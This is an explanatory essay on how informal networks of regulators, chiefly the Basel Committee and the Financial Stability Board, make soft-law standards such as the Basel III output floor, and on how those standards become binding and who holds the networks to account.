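# Accountability of informal networks of regulators: the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board and the international network of AI safety institutes

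## What are these networks, and what would it mean to hold them to account?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a standing group of 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, mostly countries but also a few others such as Hong Kong and the European Union. It writes minimum standards for banks, above all for how much of their owners' money banks must put at risk. No treaty created the committee and no parliament ratified its charter. Its standards have no legal force, but most large economies turn them into law.

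A group of this kind is called a transgovernmental network. It is a standing group of national agencies from several countries that deal with each other directly, without a treaty and largely without their foreign ministries. Its standards are soft law, which means that they are not legally binding but the member agencies expect each other to follow them. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation, is another. A third, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025), links government bodies that test advanced AI models. It is about two years old, while the Basel Committee is fifty-two.

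### The capital ratio

The committee's best-known standards concern a single fraction. A bank pays for its loans mostly with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is its owners' money plus some similar sources that can absorb losses. When loans go bad, capital takes the loss first. A capital requirement sets a minimum for this number:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

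To calculate the bottom half of the capital ratio, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a weight for its riskiness and adds up the results. Suppose it holds €100 million of government bonds with a weight of 0%, €100 million of mortgages at 50% and €100 million of company loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 50 + 100 = €150 million. If the minimum ratio is 8%, the bank needs €12 million of capital, which is 4% of its €300 million of total assets.

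Now suppose the people who write the standard cut the mortgage weight to 35%. Risk-weighted assets fall to €135 million and the required capital to €10.8 million. The 8% requirement hasn't changed, but the owners can take out €1.2 million, or the bank can lend more on the same capital.

So a good deal of the power lies in the technical detail, which has caused the committee trouble. In its official history, the Basel Committee concedes that many people lost faith in banks' reported ratios at the peak of the 2007–09 financial crisis, and that its own analyses found a worrying variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The committee agreed the final Basel III standards, which Americans call the "Basel III endgame", in 2017 and 2019. They limit how far a bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by using its own risk models.

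### How the Basel Committee began

Two banks failed in 1974, Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National in the United States. Herstatt was small, but it dealt in foreign currencies around the world. According to *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, an undated backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, Herstatt's collapse caused heavy losses at other institutions and upset the currency markets for months. The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based bank for central banks, writes in its *History* that the failures exposed a lack of efficient supervision of banks' international activities.

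At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up a committee of supervisors, which first met in February 1975. The economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the committee's early decades, found that the governors worried most about Herstatt, the turmoil in the currency markets and whether international capital flows could last, and less about which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches. Even so, the committee's first important paper, the "Concordat" of 1975, divided that work between the bank's home country and its host. The early meetings were deliberately informal. The Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder quotes Goodhart on a "conscious aim" to create a club-like atmosphere in which members could find compromises.

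Capital became the main business in the 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis worried the governors about the big banks' shrinking capital. The 1988 accord, now called Basel I, set the 8% minimum and gave banks until the end of 1992 to meet it. The Basel Committee records that virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted it, members or not, which made an agreement among supervisors from a dozen countries close to a world rule. Basel II followed in 2004 and Basel III in 2010, after the financial crisis. By then the committee had admitted China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies.

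### What the charter provides

Under its charter, last updated in June 2018, the committee "does not possess any formal supranational authority", its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members' commitments (Basel Committee, 2018). Members undertake to implement the standards at home within a timeframe that the committee sets and to let other members review their rules. They also undertake to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests" when taking part in the committee's work. This is demanding for officials whose salaries, mandates and superiors are all national. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, see a standing conflict between the official goal and each member's wish to protect its own banks, and they blame it for weak compromises.

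No country has a right to join the Basel Committee. Membership depends on how much a country's banking sector matters to international financial stability, and existing members have the main say because the committee recommends any change in membership to its oversight body. Each member sends a senior official, typically a deputy governor or a head of supervision, with authority to commit the institution. These officials decide by consensus, and the charter has no voting rule for cases where consensus fails.

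The Basel Committee reports to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, its oversight body, and seeks the group's endorsement for major decisions. The group approves the committee's charter, gives general direction to its work programme and appoints its chair for a three-year term, renewable once. But the governors and chief supervisors in the group run the same institutions that send officials to the committee. They must also choose the chair from among themselves, so the chair sits on the body that oversees the committee.

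### How a treaty organisation differs

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, contrasts this arrangement with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has binding rules. Financial regulators could not have created a similar body themselves because they have no power to sign treaties for their countries. Their international agreements bind banks only after legislation or rulemaking at home. Delimatsis and colleagues explain that, as a result, the Basel charter is not a treaty, and the committee is not an international organisation and has no legal personality, meaning that it cannot legally own property, sign a contract or appear in court.

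| | World Trade Organization | Basel Committee | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | A treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994 | A charter that governors and chief supervisors approve | A charter that G20 leaders endorsed, plus articles of association |
| Ratification | Each state accepts the treaty by its own constitutional procedure; in the United States, Congress passed an act | None | None |
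| Legal personality | Yes, under the treaty | None | Yes, as a Swiss association since 2013 |
| Budget | Member governments adopt it and pay their shares | No budget vote in the charter; the Bank for International Settlements provides the secretariat | Members approve it by consensus; the Bank for International Settlements pays nearly all of it |
| Immunity | Member states grant it under the treaty | None in the charter | Members keep whatever immunity they already have |
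| Courts | Panels rule on disputes between member states | None | Open to legal claims, but without assets to pay them |

The row on ratification probably matters most. A parliament that votes on a treaty sees the obligations before they bind the country and can reject them as a whole. Regulators settle the text of a Basel standard first, and the legislature sees it only later, if at all.

Delimatsis and colleagues give practical reasons why governments accept such a loose form, mainly that soft law is quicker to write, easier to revise and open to technical expertise, which suits a fast-changing industry. They also take a less flattering explanation from the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, which is that large jurisdictions, their banks and their regulators all gain both from common standards and from being able to bend them at home when it suits them. The two explanations are compatible,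 and both give reason to expect that the form will last.

### The Financial Stability Board and its neighbours

The Financial Stability Board has more political origins. The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors created its forerunner, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999. At their London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 leaders gave the forum a broader mandate and its present name. They endorsed the board's first charter that September and a stronger one in June 2012. In January 2013 the board turned itself into a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, which gave it legal personality (FSB, 2018).

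That legal personality gives the FSB little power over its members. The FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) creates no legal rights or obligations (Article 23). Under the articles of association, last amended in June 2025 (FSB, 2025), the board's policy decisions are not binding, a member can recuse itself from any decision that conflicts with its own legal framework, and any member may leave at any time. The plenary, in which all members sit, is the only decision-making body. It works by consensus, and a proposal passes if nobody objects after a fair chance to do so.

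In its latest annual financial report, the FSB (2026) counts 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies, with a secretariat of about 38 people. The Bank for International Settlements paid 14.9 million of the 15.2 million Swiss francs it cost to run the FSB in the year to March 2026. Finance ministries have seats on the FSB but not on the Basel Committee, so elected governments are at least more directly involved in the FSB. The Basel Committee is itself a member of the FSB.

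The Financial Stability Board is supposed to answer to the G20. Under Article 4 of its charter, it accounts to those outside its membership by publishing reports and, in particular, by reporting regularly to the G20's finance ministers, central bank governors and leaders. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) was one such report, made in October ahead of a meeting in Bangkok. Andrew Bailey chairs the board and is also governor of the Bank of England, so he belongs to the group that received the letter. The charter gives the G20 no formal means to act on these reports. The board's plenary appoints the chair, approves the budget and amends the charter. In practice the board would be foolish to ignore the G20, which created it, but the pressure to listen is political rather than a formal requirement.

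Other networks cover other parts of finance. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) writes standards for securities regulation, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) does the same for insurance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing.

### Where the idea of a network comes from

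In the year the governors created the Basel Committee, Joseph Nye and Robert Keohane (1974) criticised their fellow political scientists for treating each state as a single actor. They argued in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* that parts of governments often deal with their counterparts abroad in ways "not controlled or closely guided by the policies of cabinets or chief executives". Officials who know each other personally find this easy. They also have a motive when their department is at odds with another at home, since a foreign ally can help them win the argument. Nye and Keohane expected international organisations to become more important as places where such coalitions form. They were describing how politics works and did not offer it as a model to copy.

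In *A New World Order* (2004), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that networks of regulators, judges and legislators already did much of the governing across borders. She saw them as the best available way out of a dilemma, which is that the world needs more government than separate states can supply but hardly anyone wants a world government. Slaughter took the accountability problem seriously and thought governments could fix it, partly by building networks of legislators to match those of the regulators.

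### Accountability and legitimacy

People use "accountability" to mean almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens gives a narrower definition that an observer can check. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because, he argues, it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences need not be formal. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still get a wrong put right.

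Transparency and consultation, which institutions often present as accountability, do not meet this test. Publishing a document does not put it before anyone with a duty to judge it. Consultation takes place before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

The Basel Committee meets this definition of accountability, at least on paper. It must report to the governors and chief supervisors, who can question it, withhold their endorsement and choose a different chair next time. The Committee's *Policy development and implementation review* accurately describes it as "accountable to" this group, but the group's membership is a problem.

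*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models of who may hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, it is the people who entrusted them with power, and in the participation model, it is the people their actions affect. These groups overlap heavily in a working democracy, since voters both authorise the government and live with its decisions, but they diverge across borders. A Basel supervisor's power comes from a national legislature, by way of a central bank or agency, yet the standard also affects borrowers, depositors and small banks in countries that adopted the committee's rules without having a seat on it. They have serious grounds for complaint under the participation model but none under the delegation model.

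A body can be accepted without being accountable. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of this acceptance, most fully in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from giving the people who must live with a rule a say in it, and output legitimacy comes from the rule solving the problem. Networks of regulators have little input legitimacy and depend mainly on output legitimacy, which is risky. Delimatsis and colleagues argue that the Basel standards helped to cause the crisis of 2007–08, because they set capital too low and relied on banks' own assessments of risk. The committee's powers nevertheless grew afterwards, which suggests that its authority does not depend on output alone.

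People outside the networks can act at several points between the first draft of a standard and the rule that a bank has to obey. The earliest is participation, which means having a seat in the room or at least a chance to comment while the text is still open. Publicity lets everyone else see what the members are doing. Neither is accountability in Bovens's sense, though a forum needs information before it can judge. Parliaments and courts are forums in that sense. A parliament can summon its own regulators and change the law they work under. A court can strike down a national rule, but it can do little about a standard that has no legal force. Finally, a country can refuse to implement a standard. Refusing a Basel standard breaks no law, but the other members will grade the country's rules and publish the result.

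## How does a standard without legal force become a rule that banks must obey?

The output floor, part of the final Basel III standards, limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. The Basel Committee proposed it in December 2014 in a paper that had no legal force. On 1 January 2025, it became a legal requirement for banks in the European Union. The committee had no power to make the EU adopt it, so other pressures must have led the EU to do so.

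### The output floor, from proposal to law

A bank can calculate its risk-weighted assets in two ways. Under the standardised approach, it uses weights that supervisors set. Under the internal-model approach, which needs a supervisor's permission, it estimates most of the inputs itself. According to *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee's short guide to the reforms, models should measure risk more accurately, but banks have an incentive to produce low weights when their own estimates determine how much capital they need.

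The committee already had a floor based on the Basel I rules, but it worked badly because countries interpreted it differently and many no longer used Basel I. The Basel Committee's *Capital floors* (2014) proposed a replacement based on revised standardised weights, to guard against errors in banks' internal models and make banks' ratios easier to compare. Some banks objected that standardised weights are a cruder measure of risk than the models they would override. They also wanted any floor to apply to a bank's total rather than to each type of loan, and the committee adopted that approach.

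Serious negotiations began in 2015, when the committee created a task force to check how all its reforms fitted together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, later examined nearly 600 of the American negotiators' internal documents. Its report, *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), describes lengthy talks over the floor, which the committee's staff blamed for delaying the whole package by a year. The Americans had a competitive reason to want a strict floor. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large US banks must meet the full requirement calculated with standardised weights, whatever their models show. A high floor would bring foreign banks closer to the same requirement.

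The governors and heads of supervision finally set the level at 72.5% on 7 December 2017. It was the last open issue in the package, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, a statement from Germany's central bank. The rule is:

risk-weighted assets = the higher of (model-based risk-weighted assets) and (72.5% × standardised risk-weighted assets)

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standardised approach and €60 billion under its own models. The floor is 72.5% of €100 billion, or €72.5 billion, and the bank must use it because it is higher than €60 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, the capital the bank needs rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. This is still less than the €8 billion required under the standardised approach alone, but the floor cuts the reduction from using models from €3.2 billion to €2.2 billion.

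The governors and supervisors said they expected "full, timely and consistent implementation" when they announced the deal in the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017). Banks could still ignore the floor until somebody with legal authority acted. In the EU, the European Commission proposed a law in October 2021, which the member governments and the European Parliament then had to approve. They reached an informal agreement in June 2023 and formally approved it in April and May 2024, according to European Sources Online, a documentation service. The law applied from January 2025, as the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Capital Requirements Regulation* explains. An EU regulation binds banks directly, so no national parliament had to pass the floor again.

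The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) uses the committee's formula, including the 72.5% figure. But lawmakers phased it in, so the floor makes no difference to the bank in the example until 2028.

| Year | Floor percentage in EU law | Floor (€ billion) | Capital needed at 8% (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 50 | 4.8 |
| 2026 | 55% | 55 | 4.8 |
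| 2027 | 60% | 60 | 4.8 |
| 2028 | 65% | 65 | 5.2 |
| 2029 | 70% | 70 | 5.6 |
| From 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5 | 5.8 |

They also added temporary reliefs, some of which last until the end of 2032. One covers loans to companies that have no credit rating, which is most companies in Europe. If the bank's own model puts the chance of default at 0.5% or less, the bank may give the loan a weight of 65% when it calculates the floor. Suppose that €40 billion of the example bank's standardised total consists of such loans, at a normal weight of 100%. The relief cuts them to €26 billion and the standardised total to €86 billion. Even at the full 72.5%, the floor is then only about €62.4 billion, and the capital requirement is just under €5 billion. The relief therefore removes most of the extra billion without changing the percentage the committee agreed.

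According to the law's preamble, EU lawmakers copied the agreement to implement it "faithfully" and show commitment to their G20 partners, but softened it to avoid a significant increase in overall capital requirements. Agence Europe's *European Commission fine tunes measures aimed at finalising integration of Basel III accord* reported the Commission's 2021 estimate that the whole package, including the floor, would still raise requirements by 6.4% to 8.4% by 2030, with the largest effect on ten big institutions out of a sample of 99.

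### Promises and grades

The most direct pressure comes from the Basel Committee's charter, in which members promise each other that they will implement its standards for their internationally active banks. The officials who make this promise often run the agencies that write the domestic rules, so in many countries the people who negotiated a standard also draft the regulation. It would be awkward for them to oppose at home a text they had agreed to in Basel.

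The promise is easier to keep because members can write their exceptions into the standard beforehand, so the final text seldom requires anything that a powerful member has already ruled out. GAO found that when the committee could not reach consensus, it sometimes allowed "national discretion", meaning a choice between agreed alternatives. US law, for instance, forbids regulators to use external credit ratings in capital rules, so the final standard offers a method without them. Members could not agree on any change to the treatment of government debt, so they left it as it was.

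Even so, compliance has been slow. More than eight years after the 2017 deal, the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of member jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding Basel III reforms or were about to. The United States and the United Kingdom were among those that had postponed the reforms.

The committee's main tool for checking on its members is the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which it began in 2012. GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026), a second review under the same title, describes the programme's two parts. The first is monitoring, in which members report which standards they have adopted and the committee publishes the results on a dashboard. The second is a detailed assessment, in which a team drawn largely from other members compares a jurisdiction's rules with the standard,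 mostly from public documents. Where the team finds a difference, it uses confidential data from banks to estimate how much the difference matters. The team drafts a report and proposes grades, a separate review team examines them, and the full committee approves and publishes the result. The United States went through five such assessments between 2014 and 2023, with participants from 18 member jurisdictions.

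The committee gives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2014 it published its assessments of the two largest banking markets. It graded the US capital rules "largely compliant" overall, but gave poor grades to the rules on securitisation (the packaging of loans into securities) and on one method of measuring trading risk. It graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" overall. Eight of the 14 parts of the EU framework were compliant, but the rules on internal models for credit risk were not, and the committee gave its lowest grade, non-compliant, to the rules on the risk that the other party to a derivatives contract defaults.

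The committee deserves credit for publishing this assessment. It decides by consensus, and EU central banks and supervisors hold many of its seats, so they could presumably have fought the grade harder. But the grade had little effect. The committee can't fine a jurisdiction, suspend its banks from foreign markets or order it to change a law. It can publish the report, ask later what has changed and inform the G20. The assessors criticised, among other things, a discount on the capital that banks need for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. That discount is still in force. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) mentions it as part of the present framework, under the name "SME support factor".

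Grades seem to have been more effective with newer members. Brazil and China both amended their rules in 2013 while assessors were still examining those rules, and both received the top overall grade. They had joined the committee only in 2009 and had reputations to establish. Countries also have an incentive to make changes during an assessment, because a fault corrected before the report appears does not count against the final grade.

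### The G20, the IMF and the World Bank

G20 leaders endorsed Basel III at their Seoul summit in November 2010 and committed to implementing it fully. Their communiqué has no more legal force than a Basel standard, but it lets a finance minister who brings the rules to parliament present them as something the head of government has already promised other countries. The preamble to the EU law in effect does this. The Basel Committee (2014) also invoked the G20 when it announced its proposal for a floor, recalling that it had told the leaders a month earlier about its efforts to reduce variation in banks' ratios.

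Members of the Financial Stability Board also undertake to implement international financial standards, undergo peer reviews by other members and take part in assessments by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Each peer review covers either one country or one reform across all members, and leads to published recommendations. The board has gone further with countries outside its membership. In 2011 it publicly named Libya and Venezuela as non-cooperative after reviewing whether countries met international standards for sharing information and cooperating with foreign supervisors.

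The IMF and the World Bank reach far more countries. Under their Financial Sector Assessment Program, which began in 1999, visiting experts examine a country's financial system. They often grade its bank supervision against the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*, 29 basic requirements such as an independent supervisor with adequate powers. The IMF carries out these assessments alone in rich countries and jointly with the World Bank in developing ones. Two treaty organisations that also lend money therefore judge countries by standards that supervisors wrote for themselves.

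The core principles let a country set its own capital rules, provided they are prudent, instead of adopting Basel II or Basel III. But once it declares that it has adopted one of these frameworks, assessors can judge it against that framework. The pressure to adopt one is partly indirect, because a finance ministry that expects to need a loan, or wants a good report to show investors, has a reason to choose rules that assessors already know.

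### Foreign markets and domestic statutes

A country with a large market can make Basel-style rules a condition of doing business there on favourable terms. A foreign bank that wants to run a broad financial business in the United States, including securities and insurance, must show the Federal Reserve (the Fed) that it is well capitalised. The Fed's regulations offer a simpler way to do this if the bank's home supervisor has adopted capital standards consistent with the Basel accord.

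The EU applies similar pressure through the price of credit. When an EU bank lends to a bank in another country, it may treat the borrower as a bank only if that country's regulation is equivalent to the EU's. Otherwise it must treat the loan as a loan to an ordinary company, and such loans often have a higher risk weight. If the weight on a €100 million loan goes from 40% to 100%, the capital the lender must hold against it rises from €3.2 million to €8 million. The lender will probably pass on some of that cost to the borrower. A country whose banks borrow heavily from Europe therefore has a reason to satisfy the Commission that its regulation is equivalent, even if it has never been a member of the Basel Committee.

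This works much less well between equals. The Commission included the United States on its first list of equivalent countries in December 2014, despite known gaps in the American rules, because leaving it out would have been expensive for European banks. Competition can even weaken a standard, because regulators in each large market watch what the others do. Under the 2024 EU law, the Commission may soften or postpone the rules on trading risk if other jurisdictions implement them differently, and it has already used this power.

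Some pressure to follow Basel standards comes from national law. In the UK, the Financial Services Act 2021 required the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, to have regard to the relevant Basel standards when it makes certain capital rules. It also had to consider the UK's standing as a base for international banks and the supply of finance to the economy. The duty to "have regard" is weak, because the regulator may depart from Basel after considering it properly. But it must be able to explain why, so the standard is the natural starting point. In the US, the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 instead requires the chair of the Fed and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

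### The route through supervisory guidance

The EU adopted the output floor through a law with a recorded vote. A regulator can also act on an international standard through supervisory guidance, which tells banks how the regulator expects them to manage their risks. To make a binding rule in the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and be ready to defend the rule in court. It can issue guidance without taking these steps. Guidance has no legal force, but the agency's examiners visit the bank regularly and give it confidential ratings, so a bank that depends on their goodwill may follow the guidance anyway.

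In *Transparency in Global Governance*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner (2024) argued that this route carries policy from Basel into American practice. Her main example was climate risk. The Basel Committee published two reports on it in April 2021 and a set of supervisory principles in June 2022. In October 2023 the Fed issued its own principles for large banks. Like the committee, the Fed distinguished physical risk, such as flood damage to mortgaged houses, from transition risk, such as losses on loans to oil companies as the economy moves away from fossil fuels.

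Skinner pointed out that Congress had never told the Fed to address climate change. But the Fed's general duty to keep banks safe and sound is so loosely defined that the Fed could act without a new law. Climate became a priority in 2022, after a new vice chair for supervision took over. On this view, an official can use an international body to bring in a policy that would not have passed a vote at home.

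The order of the documents suggests influence but doesn't establish who influenced whom. Americans helped to write the Basel principles. Kevin Stiroh, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, co-chaired the committee's task force on climate risk with a European central banker. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US agency, published draft climate principles for large banks in December 2021, six months before the committee finished its own. The Fed put its draft out for public comment a year after the Comptroller's, although it was only guidance. American supervisors may have taken their own ideas to Basel as much as they brought foreign ones back. If so, Congress was still left out, but the "European view" that worried Skinner was less foreign.

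It is also unclear how binding the guidance ever became. Under a rule that the Fed adopted in 2021, its examiners may not criticise or penalise a bank merely for departing from guidance. Skinner conceded that the Fed had gone no further than guidance and a voluntary exercise in which banks modelled climate scenarios, while the European Central Bank was reportedly preparing fines. By October 2025 the Fed and the other US bank regulators had withdrawn the climate principles. They could do so easily because no statute prevented it, and the same lack of formality had made the principles easy to introduce.

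A European Commission complaint about the EU's own rulebook supports Skinner's more general point about guidance. The Commission says that supervisors, banks' compliance officers and external auditors often treat soft law as binding, and that banks sometimes ask for more guidance themselves to reduce the risk of getting something wrong. A compliance officer gains little by ignoring a document that the examiner has read, so a standard could become binding in practice even where no official intends it to.

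### Countries outside the committee

Like Basel I, the committee's later standards have spread far beyond its members. In *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (2018), Stefan Hohl and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements surveyed a hundred jurisdictions outside the committee. Most had adopted at least part of Basel II or Basel III, or were doing so. They tended to adopt the simpler standardised methods but not the internal models.

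Poor countries may have little reason to want these rules. Delimatsis and colleagues argue that the committee designs them mainly for advanced economies, that poorer countries have no representation in the negotiations, and that full implementation can cost them disproportionately more. They expect such countries to implement the standards half-heartedly at best. This is plausible, and it means a count of adopting countries overstates how far the standards change what banks do, because a regulator can copy a rule into its handbook without having the staff to enforce it.

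In *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), Emily Jones and colleagues used case studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America to examine why developing countries adopt Basel standards. They found that reputation mattered a great deal. Politicians wanted to attract foreign investors, banks with plans to expand abroad wanted to look well regulated, and supervisors wanted the respect of their foreign colleagues. In Ethiopia, where these motives were absent, the government at the time kept foreign banks out and directed much of the lending itself, and regulators showed little interest in moving beyond Basel I.

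Nobody has a good estimate of how much a country loses by staying out of Basel, but there is one for a related network, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls on money laundering and have agreed to fix them under closer monitoring. It does not ask its members to impose sanctions on these countries, so any economic damage comes from banks and investors who see the listing and decide that business there is too risky or too much trouble.

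Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF measured that damage in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), using data on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Countries on the list often have other problems that put investors off, so the study had to separate the effect of listing from the effect of those problems. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to pick out, from a large set of country characteristics, the ones that helped to predict either capital inflows or a place on the list, and held those constant. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all declined.

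This is a very large effect for a list with no legal force, and it should be read with some caution. The method can only allow for differences that appear in the data. If a corruption scandal both frightened investors and led the task force to look more closely, the scandal caused part of the estimated fall. The result also concerns money laundering, where a bank that deals with the wrong customer risks heavy fines at home. A lender faces no such risk in dealing with a country that has not adopted the output floor, so ignoring a Basel standard probably does a country much less harm.

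### Who is bound in practice

A standard can be binding in practice for a small economy that depends on foreign money. The IMF may assess the country's compliance, foreign supervisors may set the terms on which its banks operate abroad, and investors can leave. Such a country can seldom retaliate or change the standard. Membership of the FATF does not fully protect a country from being put on its grey list. South Africa and Turkey are both members and have spent time on the list, although no G7 country ever has.

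Basel standards constrain the largest jurisdictions less. The EU and the United States can usually depart from a standard with few consequences, because no outside lender can press them to comply and few countries would shut out their banks. They do risk losing influence over the next negotiation and the assurance that others will keep their side of the bargain. Those risks were enough to get the output floor into EU law against the interests of several of Europe's biggest banks, but may not be enough to keep it there unchanged. In July 2026 the European Commission restated its commitment to the Basel standards, noted that some other jurisdictions had removed the floor, and announced that it would make its own proposals on the subject. Berrigan (2026), the Commission's most senior official for financial services, expects them in the first quarter of 2027, before the floor would require the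 bank in the example to hold any extra capital.

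## Who is in the room, and what can everyone else see?

The jurisdictions that can most easily depart from a Basel standard also help to write it, in meetings closed to the public. Outsiders see a draft when the committee asks for comments, and later the final text. GAO's 2025 review of the final Basel III standards shows some of what happened in between, because its auditors read the American negotiators' briefing notes, talking points and emails, though they could not get the committee's unpublished papers.

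### How a draft becomes a standard

Officials worked on the final Basel III standards at four levels. Working groups and temporary task forces of specialists wrote the technical text. They reported to the Policy Development Group, which managed the work on each reform and tried to settle questions the specialists could not. The full committee sat above that group, and the governors and heads of supervision sat above the committee.

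The full committee first set a work plan. In one early plan, it told the working groups to write credit-risk standards that would restrict banks' use of their own models. The specialists then drafted proposals and passed them up, and any higher level could send a draft back for more work. A group that could not agree either offered several options or asked for instructions.

The groups also tested their drafts on data that banks volunteered about their loans and trading positions. The committee's analysts applied the proposed weights to this data to see how much capital requirements would change. One such study in 2015 found that a new standardised method for trading risk set requirements nearly nine times higher than banks' own models did, so the committee adjusted the method.

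Every level decides by consensus, without voting. American officials told GAO that members could agree to publish a draft while disliking parts of it, because publication meant only that the draft was ready for comment. Where members still disagree at the end, national discretion lets them all accept one document and apply it differently. For example, the final standard for operational risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and the like) multiplies a bank's capital requirement by a factor that rises with its past losses. But any country may set the factor to 1 for all its banks, as the EU and the UK have done, so that a bank with a long record of fines needs no more capital for operational risk than one with the same income and no fines.

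The committee's work this year on the largest banks shows the usual order of events. Supervisors score banks to decide which are systemically important worldwide and how much extra capital each of these needs. In March 2026 the governors and heads of supervision endorsed a review of part of the scoring. In May the committee agreed to consult on how the scores treat business across borders within the European banking union (Bank for International Settlements (BIS), *Basel Committee agrees to publish report on information and communication technology risk*, 2026). On 16 October it published the consultation on the scoring method, along with final rules against "window dressing", in which a bank shrinks briefly around the reporting date to lower its score (BIS, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). It first asked for comments on window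 dressing in March 2024, so even a fairly narrow change took more than two and a half years.

The last step before publication is endorsement by the governors and heads of supervision, who are formally outside the drafting process. GAO found that the American members of this group had directed the negotiations throughout. Their staff consulted them on any proposal that looked controversial or would have a large effect on US banks. This probably makes the US negotiating position consistent, but it also makes their endorsement a weak independent check, because they are judging a text they helped to steer.

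### Members, observers and the rest

Until 2009 the committee's members came from 13 countries, all in Europe or North America except Japan. These countries wrote Basel II. After the financial crisis broke, the G20 leaders pressed the standard-setters to admit large emerging economies, and the committee more than doubled its membership. Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea joined in March 2009. Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey followed in June. The European Union became a member in its own right in 2014, the year the European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks.

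The Basel Committee has had members from 28 jurisdictions since its last expansion. Chile, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are observers, so they can follow the discussions but have no part in the decisions. South Africa is the only African member.

Some of the excluded countries are rich, and a few have to apply the standards directly. Only eight of the EU's 27 countries have national seats on the Basel Committee. The European Central Bank can speak for the euro area, but it does not supervise banks in Denmark and Poland, which are outside the euro and the banking union. Danish and Polish banks must still obey the output floor because it is in an EU regulation, though their governments did get a vote on that regulation. A supervisor in Kenya or Peru has no second chance to influence the standards, but its government can decline to adopt them.

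The committee does consult non-members. One of its four standing groups, the Basel Consultative Group, is for outreach to other supervisors. The Financial Stability Board has six regional groups that bring in about 70 more jurisdictions. Non-members can give their views through these groups, but only members can withhold consent to a decision.

A seat doesn't guarantee much influence either. The United States has four member institutions, and each sent people to the full committee, the Policy Development Group and the main working groups. The Fed also co-chaired the group on trading risk for several years, lent staff to the secretariat and ran four impact analyses in 2018 and 2019 alone. Few newer members can match this. In a 2016 chapter on emerging countries and Basel III, the political economist Andrew Walter asked why these countries' engagement was still low years after their admission.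 A supervisor with a handful of capital specialists needs them at home, but the working groups that handle the important details meet at least four times a year.

### Who writes to the committee

People outside the Basel Committee can comment on its proposals by letter. Between 2011 and 2019 the committee published 13 consultation papers on the final Basel III standards and received about 750 comment letters. GAO classed about 18% of them as American, using a broad definition that covered any letter with at least one author or member based in the United States, including those from many worldwide trade associations. The American share ranged from about 13% on operational risk to 38% on the leverage ratio, a simpler requirement that ignores risk weights. Only eight American letters dealt with the output floor.

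These are small numbers for rules that affect most of the world's large banks. When the US agencies proposed domestic rules to carry out the first Basel III package in 2012, they received about 2,500 comments, many of them from small local banks. People seem to notice a capital standard when their own regulator proposes it, but by then the regulator has usually agreed the main points abroad.

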